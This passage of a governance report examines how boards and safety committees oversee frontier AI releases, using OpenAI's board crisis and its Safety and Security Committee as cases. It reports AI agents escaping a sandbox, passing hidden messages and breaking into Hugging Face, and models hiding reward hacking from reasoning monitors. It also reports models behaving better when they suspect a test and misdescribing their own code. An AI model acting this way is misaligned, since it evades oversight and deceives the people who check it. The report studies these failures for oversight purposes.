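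Sutskever's testimony is the most awkward for the former directors, because he was one of them and had wanted Altman gone. He called the process "rushed" and blamed this on the board's inexperience. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what the board was inexperienced in, he answered, "In board matters." Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But the remark also reflects badly on him, and the gaps he admitted in his own memo support it.

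The court in *Musk v. Altman* did not decide whether Altman had misled his board or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that a jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

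### What more technical knowledge would have changed

Hardly any of the facts the outside directors missed were technical. Anyone can understand that a product has launched, that a panel approved one feature and not three, or that the chief executive owns a fund. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, made a similar point. When OpenAI's lawyer said that Schizer knew nothing about AI, he replied that he did not need to in order to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. He added that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it needed none, a board could not accept that, even if the model proved safe.

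Technical knowledge would have helped directors assess management's explanations. Suppose management had argued that a new model didn't need review because it was so similar to one the panel had already reviewed. A director with only AI literacy would have had to take that on trust, while one with evaluative competence could have asked what had changed and whether the old tests covered it. Judging the quality of the reviews also required expertise. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She could apparently tell that the methods were poor, but that judgement was of little use if she didn't know which models the panel had reviewed.

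One decision before the board did depend on technical knowledge, but of nuclear fusion rather than AI. OpenAI considered a large energy contract with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both disclosed their interests and did not vote, so the directors knew what they needed to about the conflict. Zilis was still uneasy because Helion had not shown that it could produce power at scale, and she thought the contract was a "major bet on a speculative technology". An independent fusion expert would have helped the board more than further disclosure.

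Most of the failures before the dismissal were failures of information rights. Directors usually have a legal right to inspect a company's records, but they won't ask for the file on a test in India if they don't know the test took place. To be useful, the right must also entitle directors to information they haven't asked for. The safety committee chair now has a right to OpenAI's regular board papers, but the board's own papers were the problem in 2022, and the value of this right still depends on what management puts in them.

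The outside directors also lacked independent channels to staff. Murati wrote down her complaints about Altman's leadership in September 2022 and seems to have given them to Altman himself. They concerned management and constant changes of priority more than safety. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for a year or so before he approached Toner. The outside directors heard these concerns in full only much later, when the two insiders chose to speak.

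In the dismissal itself, the board lacked skill in governance. More experienced directors would probably have put the main accusations to Altman, asked Murati whether she would stand by her evidence in public, hired lawyers to interview the people named in the memo, and had a successor ready. OpenAI's board instead replaced Murati within days with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Sutskever testified that during the same weekend the directors discussed a merger in which their rival Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The directors had some reason for secrecy, since Sutskever feared that Altman would shut down their discussions about removing him if he heard of them, but lawyers could have interviewed the witnesses in confidence.

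A better process might still have failed, because employees who could leave together for Microsoft had considerable real authority over who ran OpenAI, whatever the directors knew. The board also lost some of its competence as a result of the attempt. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the replacement directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left.

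### Procedures that would have helped

Outside directors can meet members of the safety team and the company's lawyers several times a year without the chief executive in the room. These meetings should be routine, so that nobody has to justify asking for one or sees one as a sign of a crisis. Directors should also hear from more than one person about anything serious. Murati discovered the discrepancy about GPT-4 Turbo by asking Kwon one question, which any director with access to him could also have asked.

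Access to directors does little good if staff are afraid to use it. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. OpenAI's exit agreements also allowed the company to cancel the shares of departing staff who criticised it. Altman said in 2024 that the company had never used the clause and should never have had it. Contracts for current and former staff should therefore state that nothing in them restricts speaking to a director. But employees with personal grievances will use the same channel, so directors will have to check what they hear before acting on it.

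For every release, the safety panel can keep a written record of the exact version and features it considered, the date, its decision and any conditions. The record should also include any decision that a model needs no review, with who made it and why. The directors should be able to open the record themselves instead of relying on the chief executive's summary. A director with only AI literacy could then have compared Altman's list of three approved features with the panel's record, which would have listed one. The board would still need someone with evaluative competence to judge whether a review was any good.

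One named officer should have a duty to report incidents to all the directors at the same time, within a fixed number of days, and the chief executive should have no power to hold the report back. Incidents should include any use of a model without a required review, because a definition limited to events that harmed someone would probably have missed the test in India, where the known problem was the missing approval. The definition should also cover use by partners, since Microsoft ran that test. The launch of ChatGPT would still not count as an incident, so the board also needs advance notice of every public release, including those that management considers minor.

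## Judging whether the safety evidence supports a release

Suppose a board's directors, unlike OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, know that a new model is coming and get the full safety report two weeks before the launch. They still have to decide whether the evidence supports a release, and they could read every page and reach the wrong conclusion.

The reports are long and technical. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control in more than 90 pages, with separate sections on how testers drew out the model's abilities and whether the model recognised the tests. Studies of how well non-specialists judge such documents are hard to find, so working out how much competence the reports require means going through the reader's tasks one at a time.

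### What the developer tested

The model in the report may differ from the one customers will use. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but METR (2026) dated its observations to 23 September and elsewhere called the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". Anthropic may have changed the model substantially in the seven weeks between. A director with AI literacy can compare the dates and ask what changed, but deciding whether the changes undermine the earlier results takes evaluative competence.

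The reader also needs to know where the evidence came from. METR's outside assessment of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, relied mainly on background about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR discloses all this near the top of the assessment, so a careful reader with no technical training can see that much of the evidence came from the developer.

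Some safety reports are published too late to inform the release decision. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) says that Google published its safety report weeks after it released the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". A board should ask for the internal results instead of waiting for the public version.

### How hard the testers tried

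In some early evaluations, Anthropic's testers left out techniques for "elicitation", which means drawing out everything a model can do.

Simple techniques, such as allowing repeated attempts, can greatly change a score. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a tester who allows a single attempt will report a 10% success rate. An attacker who asks 20 times and can recognise a correct answer will succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

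Refusals can also hide ability. A model that declines to plan a covert influence campaign will score badly at planning one, but someone who bypasses the refusals may get an excellent plan. To deal with this, Anthropic ran its influence-campaign test on a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The variant was more capable at the test than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

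Tests can be too easy as well. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this was a judgement based on all the available evidence, including some that Anthropic had shared, rather than a test result.

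An overseer needs only AI literacy to ask whether testers gave the model repeated attempts and tested variants that don't refuse. Judging whether that testing was enough requires evaluative competence, including a rough idea of how much each technique adds. Filling a gap in the testing requires a practitioner.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose testers give a model 300 chances to do something dangerous and it never does. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would therefore pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time, so the testers cannot rule out a rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 10 million uses, that rate would mean about 100,000 failures.

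The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 trials are too few to show it. When a test finds no failures, the highest failure rate it leaves open is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

This calculation rests on two assumptions that favor the developer. The first is that the 300 trials were independent. If they were 30 situations repeated ten times each, and the model did much the same thing on every repeat, the test would contain little more information than 30 trials, and a failure rate of nearly 10% would remain possible. The second is that real use resembles the test, but people trying to misuse a model look for requests that work and share them with each other.

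Small samples leave much doubt about the failure rate even when failures do occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined tests of Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate in that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

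A very small percentage can still represent many cases. Anthropic reported in the Mythos 5.1 system card that its monitoring found one type of misbehaviour, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In 10 million outputs, that could be up to 1,000 cases, not including any that the monitoring missed.

A director with AI literacy can learn to divide 3 by the number of trials, but judging whether the trials were independent and resembled real use takes evaluative competence.

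### What the number counts

An accident at Google shows how a safety measurement can improve while the problem it measures gets worse. Developers train models by rewarding good solutions, but models sometimes earn the reward by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then reduce the penalty by not writing about the shortcuts it took.

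Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full report. During training, hacking-related wording fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, and there were 100 at the start, the totals look like this:

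| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the telltale words appeared 61% less often. A board that saw only the 61% figure could easily have concluded that the training was fixing the problem, when hacking had become more common and about four times as much of it was silent. By the end, a monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed more than a third of the hacks.

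No board had to make a decision based on this chart, because the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google also had a comparison that supports its explanation, since hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the grader could not see the written reasoning.

Anyone can ask whether a figure counts bad actions or only mentions of them, but thinking to ask it unprompted is harder and probably requires having seen a similar mistake before. That is a good reason to have at least one person with evaluative competence read the report before the meeting.

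### Whether the model recognised the test

Tests predict a model's behaviour in real use only if the model would act the same way when it isn't being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes one of the most encouraging results of 2026 hard to interpret.

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). This looks like a twelvefold improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic concedes makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. When AISI tested a pre-release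 version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its values and conduct, in 96% of cases.

Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and AISI's tests were not the sandbox tests. Suppose, though, that the model had suspected a test in 96 of every 100 sandbox scenarios. The overall result of 3.1% would then be consistent with very different models:

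| Effect of suspicion on the model's behaviour | Rate when it suspects a test | Rate when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Cuts misbehaviour by about four-fifths | 2.7% | 13% |
| Prevents misbehaviour completely | 0% | 78% |

The middle row is based on a small experiment with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher chose the most revealing change from earlier work, tried it on one task and called the findings very tentative, so the ratio may not hold for sandboxes at all.

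Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. The direction isn't obvious, because a model that thinks a scenario is a safety test tends to behave better, while one that thinks it is a puzzle or fiction may behave worse because nothing in it seems real.

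The sandbox result is still modest evidence that Anthropic's newer models really do break out of sandboxes less often. Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although Anthropic found it less aware of being tested. If suspicion of being tested explained the whole improvement, Opus 5.5 should probably have done noticeably worse than Mythos 5.2.

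A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained that way is poor evidence of research skill, though it may be good evidence of other skills.

A director with AI literacy can ask how often the model suspected a test, how its behaviour differed when it did, and how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. The last figure is easy to forget, but it matters because if the model suspects tests just as often in real work, its good behaviour should carry over. Getting these answers takes practitioners with access to the model, and interpreting them takes evaluative competence.

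### Which safeguards the result assumes

Some results describe a model on its own, and others describe it with filters, monitoring and restrictions on who can use it. A reader who confuses the two can overestimate or underestimate the risk. AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so the rate of 9 runs in 43 doesn't predict what would happen with an ordinary customer. A low rate with every safeguard on wouldn't show that the model itself is safe either, since safeguards can fail.

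Safeguards may also differ between customers. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A board approving both products therefore needs a separate safety argument for each. The argument for Fable depends mainly on whether the safeguards hold, while the argument for Mythos also depends on whether Anthropic has chosen the right customers.

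A board can learn very little about a safeguard from the number of requests it blocks. Pogorelec reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Both can be true, depending on which requests are no longer blocked. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous, and the new ones block 450. If all 550 of the newly permitted requests are harmless, the public loses no protection. If blocking fell by the same proportion for dangerous and harmless requests, 55 dangerous requests now get through. The board needs to know what share of dangerous requests the safeguards stop, which has to be measured separately.

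Any director can list the safeguards that a result depends on and ask which will be running on the day of release. Finding out whether a safeguard holds against a determined attacker takes practitioners who can attack it themselves.

### What the framework then requires

Once the directors know what the evidence shows, they have to apply the developer's rules to it. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It therefore released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. Directors need only AI literacy to check that the developer has applied the safeguards it promised for each threshold reached.

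Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is much harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, wrote that these decisions come down to "vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. For example, in one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, a board can't tell whether the model fell just short of the threshold or well short.

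The threshold for automating AI research was a closer call. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The 1.9 estimate is slightly below a doubling, but the range extends to 3, so it doesn't settle the question. The two organisations may also have measured slightly different things. A director with AI literacy could notice that the numbers are close, but deciding whether they are comparable would take evaluative competence.

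Developers sometimes change the thresholds too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. A developer may have a good reason for a change, such as discovering that the old wording measured the wrong thing. Directors can protect themselves by asking what the old threshold would have required for the same model.

### Questions a non-specialist can ask

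Members of an oversight body can ask the following questions without technical training. The questions work best when sent in writing before the meeting, with a request to cite the part of the report or underlying records that each answer comes from.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did you test exactly what you plan to release? | "No, we tested a version from September. Here is what changed and which tests we repeated." | "It's essentially the same model." |
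| What could have produced a higher score, and did you try it? | Names the techniques, what each one added, and what the team had no time for. | "We followed our standard process." |
| How many different situations did you test, and what failure rate can't you rule out? | "300 situations and no failures, so the rate could still be about 1%." | "We found no failures." |
| Does this figure count what the model did, or what it wrote about doing? | Gives both, and explains any difference. | "The trend is in the right direction." |
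| How did the model behave when it did not suspect a test? | Gives separate rates, and says how uncertain they are. | "It behaves the same either way", with no figures. |
| Which safeguards does this result depend on, and who has tried to break them? | Names the safeguards, the attackers, the time they had and what got through. | "We have several layers of protection." |
| What result would have made you recommend against release? | A specific result, in a document from before the test. | "We look at the whole picture." |

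A good, honest answer may reveal a gap in the testing. If a safety lead admits that the team had no time to test for something, the directors have a reason to consider using whatever power they have to delay the release.

Managers who know the questions in advance will learn what good answers sound like. The directors can put the same questions separately to the person who ran the tests, then investigate any disagreements between the two sets of answers first. Separate questioning doesn't help if everyone at the company shares the same mistaken belief.

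### Where a specialist has to take over

The researcher who studied Fable 5.2 almost missed one such mistake. On a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, peralice found a cheating rate of only about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The cases flagged by the automatic grader looked at first like grader errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed innocent. But the numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from the ones in its code. Questioning managers who had only skimmed the descriptions would not have exposed this, because someone had to compare the descriptions with the code to find it.

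A specialist is also needed when the answer to a question is "we don't know". For example, if testers did not measure how a model's behaviour changes when it detects signs of a test, a specialist has to run matched tests with and without those signs.

Reviewing long safety arguments takes a different kind of specialist, who may never work with the model directly. In its August report, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not discovered is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and separately based on its assessment of the current models. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with deliberately adversarial training, and separately based on an examination of the specific training processes.

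Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each would wrongly reassure Anthropic about one misaligned model in four. If their errors are independent, all four would be wrong for only one misaligned model in 256. If all four depend on the same faulty assumption, the figure could be close to one in four. At least two of them look connected, because models that recognise tests could have passed both the earlier assessments and the current ones. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which no board should count as an independent check on an argument about Claude models.

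Working out how far the four arguments overlap takes evaluative competence and several days of reading, but a director with AI literacy can at least ask what single mistake would make all four wrong.

The specialists' job may be getting harder. *Loss of Oversight*, a study for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. If tests before release become less informative, boards will have to rely more on monitoring afterwards, which helps only with harms the developer can notice and reverse in time.

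When a board brings in a specialist, the specialist should choose which transcripts to read, since a sample picked by the developer may leave out unfavorable ones. They should also have the model's code and outputs as well as its descriptions of them, and be able to rerun at least a few tests. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which was enough for a small number of tests, so a board that wants a more thorough check has to arrange it well before management sets a launch date.

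## Delaying a release or stopping a test: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

An overseer who finds a gap in the safety evidence needs the power to delay the release until the gap is filled. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power, and outsiders know more about how it has used it than about how any comparable committee has acted, mainly because its chair testified in *Musk v. Altman*. But the committee mainly reviews releases rather than tests, so it was badly placed to prevent an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and broke into another company's systems.

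### From advisory group to independent committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. Five senior employees also sat on it: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

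This version of the committee probably had the most practitioner competence, since five of its ten members ran the relevant work at OpenAI. It was also the least independent, because those five were reviewing processes that they or their colleagues managed, and their chief executive served on the committee with them.

After the 90 days, the committee recommended independent governance, and the board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) set out the new arrangement in September. Kolter became chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, and Altman, Taylor and the employees left. The committee also gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI had given up most of the committee's technical knowledge in exchange for independence, and relied on one expert to replace it.

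The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee more permanent in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The committee stays inside the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and keeps its power to halt a release. On safety and security matters, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation also gets access to the company's models, research and employees.

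Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But a board can take back powers it granted by its own vote, and OpenAI has now promised two state governments that the committee will have these powers.

The limits of those powers are still unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, pointed out in September that OpenAI has not published the contract behind those powers or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". A decision to let a hacking test continue after a security alert should count under any sensible definition, but outsiders can't confirm that it does.

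| Member | Background | Seat on the for-profit company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Full member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general; former head of US Cyber Command | Full member |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Full member |
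| Paul Christiano, from September 2026 | AI alignment researcher; adviser to the US government on testing frontier models | Observer |

Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher on the committee. Nakasone's experience of cyber operations was also directly relevant to what happened in July. D'Angelo has a commercial interest to manage because, according to Not For Private Gain, Quora's chatbot platform is a major customer of OpenAI.

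### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI has not published a full procedure. Its 2024 announcement, the OpenAI technical report on the July incident and Kolter's testimony together suggest roughly the following steps:

1. Staff test the model and compare the results with the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.
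3. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.
4. The committee can ask for more data before its final review, and can then delay the release or require further safeguards.
5. After the release, the committee receives reports on how the company is monitoring the model.

By the third step, two groups of OpenAI employees have already interpreted the evidence. An expert chair is useful here because he can ask about results missing from the briefing.

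The procedure also relies on the company to decide which releases are "major", and in 2022 OpenAI's management apparently did not think ChatGPT important enough to mention to its outside directors. The procedure starts only when OpenAI plans a release, so these steps would not bring a model built purely for research to the committee, however dangerous it was to test.

### Two formal requests for delay

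In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The following May he testified under oath that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said the committee had met no pushback.

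This is evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted to know how many decisions had changed after a challenge, and Kolter's answer is at least two, plus an unknown number of informal delays. The informal delays may reveal more about competence. A committee with only AI literacy can vote to postpone a launch, but someone has to know what complete evidence looks like to notice that data are missing.

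Kolter's testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge how strong the committee is. He did not identify the models, and the public does not know why the committee wanted the delays, how long they lasted or how many releases it had reviewed. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a much more demanding committee than two in fifty. Kolter was also describing his own work, in a trial where OpenAI was a defendant and had an interest in appearing well supervised.

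The lack of pushback is ambiguous too. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee's judgement, or they may see no point in arguing because they know it could order a delay. The committee may also have asked only for delays that the managers would have accepted anyway. An expensive delay that management opposed would be a harder test of the committee's authority, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

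### The warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training a research model that it never planned to release. It later gave the model difficult cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, so that testers could see everything it could do. OpenAI meant to keep the AI agents in these tests away from the internet and, for the most part, from each other. The agents found ways around both restrictions. They left each other messages in an internal service for distributing software, and some eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were mainly looking for answers to the test. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part.

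About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The dates below come from two OpenAI publications, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI understood |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
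| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to the message board, and they advised that the test did not have to stop | Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the software service, and staff opened a security incident | Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the tests after making repairs | Staff had blocked the routes they knew about |
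| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | No alert followed until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not know its models were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stop the tests | On 20 July staff connected the tests to Hugging Face |
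| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | The full investigation took until late August |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model | |

When staff noticed the message board again on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, they also saw that agents were using the service as a route into the network. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue. One plausible reason is that the agents' task was to hack, so signs of hacking did not alarm them.

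OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs and reported them to more senior people contributed to the incident. It is now writing clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Staff seem to have lacked a clear instruction to stop when in doubt, and a way to get the separate observations to one person who could put them together.

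### What the committee knew

OpenAI has not disclosed what role, if any, the committee played before the incident, or whether anybody told Kolter or his colleagues about the observations in May, the alert in June or the administrator-level compromise found on 5 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls.

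The committee probably did not know about the message board. The leaders handling the July incident had not grasped its significance, so they could hardly have explained it to anyone else. Kolter's right to information would not have helped, because it covers what the for-profit company's directors receive, and they were unlikely to hear of a problem that had not reached the incident leaders. Those leaders did know about the compromise on 5 July, however, and could have called Kolter the same day.

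If the committee knew and agreed to let the tests resume, it made a serious error of judgement, and having an expert as chair did not prevent it. OpenAI could settle whether the committee knew by publishing the dates it told the committee about each event.

Ordinary meetings would have been too slow for most of these warnings. The committee's schedule isn't public, but if it meets once a month, a report written in late May would have reached a meeting before the intrusion began on 11 July. A report written on 27 June would have had roughly an even chance, and one written on 5 July about one chance in five.

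Stopping a test can be more urgent than delaying a release. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they get a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Part-time directors can't work at that speed, however much they know about AI. But they can insist in advance that on-call staff have the authority to stop a test, and check later that staff used it when they should have.

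The decision to restart a test is better suited to a committee. OpenAI resumed the tests about two days after opening the security incident, which was enough time to consult the committee's chair. A machine-learning professor or a former head of Cyber Command might well have asked what the agents had been doing inside the service and whether anyone had read their messages. OpenAI plans to define who can approve a restart, but it has not said publicly that the committee will be involved.

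The committee could also have found one important weakness months earlier without any technical expertise, because any director could have asked for a list of the tests that ran without monitoring. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring methods with hindsight.

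### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI has since shown that it can stop its own work at considerable expense. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the framework's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. TechSpot noted that the company did not say when the slowdown had started or when it would end. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

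The second pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. OpenAI also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

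These pauses are weak evidence of how much power the committee has. OpenAI announced the August pause without mentioning the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee ordered it, suggested it or only heard about it. Management had other reasons to stop, including an embarrassing public incident and pressure from lawmakers to slow down.

The state of the Preparedness Framework is easier to judge. OpenAI had planned to update the framework, including its safeguards for critical-level models, before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had classified Astra as critical for hacking without updating the framework, which it had last changed in April 2025. The framework calls for a review at least once a year. A review that changed nothing would technically satisfy this, but the document still described OpenAI's old corporate structure and omitted the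 committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI promised in August to update it.

In 2024 OpenAI gave the committee the job of approving its safety framework, so it presumably shares responsibility for letting the framework go out of date. Members didn't need machine-learning knowledge to check the document's date or to ask, before OpenAI had a critical model, what rules would apply to one.

The 2025 agreements also require the for-profit company to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards OpenAI's mission. A year had passed by late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. The committee does not seem to have published an account of its role in the incident either.

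### Part-time members with no known staff

In its September assessment, the Not For Private Gain coalition argues that the committee may be too small and too busy for its job. All its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone works full-time helping them oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but those it has announced work on grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive.

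The coalition was also troubled by testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor replied that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. Still, this was an odd description from the chairman of a nonprofit that can halt the company's releases.

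OpenAI's commitments on paper are fairly generous. The company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the committee is supposed to have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The agreement for this support isn't public, so Kolter may have more help than his critics know about. But OpenAI has announced the foundation's other hires, and after July it had good reason to mention any oversight staff.

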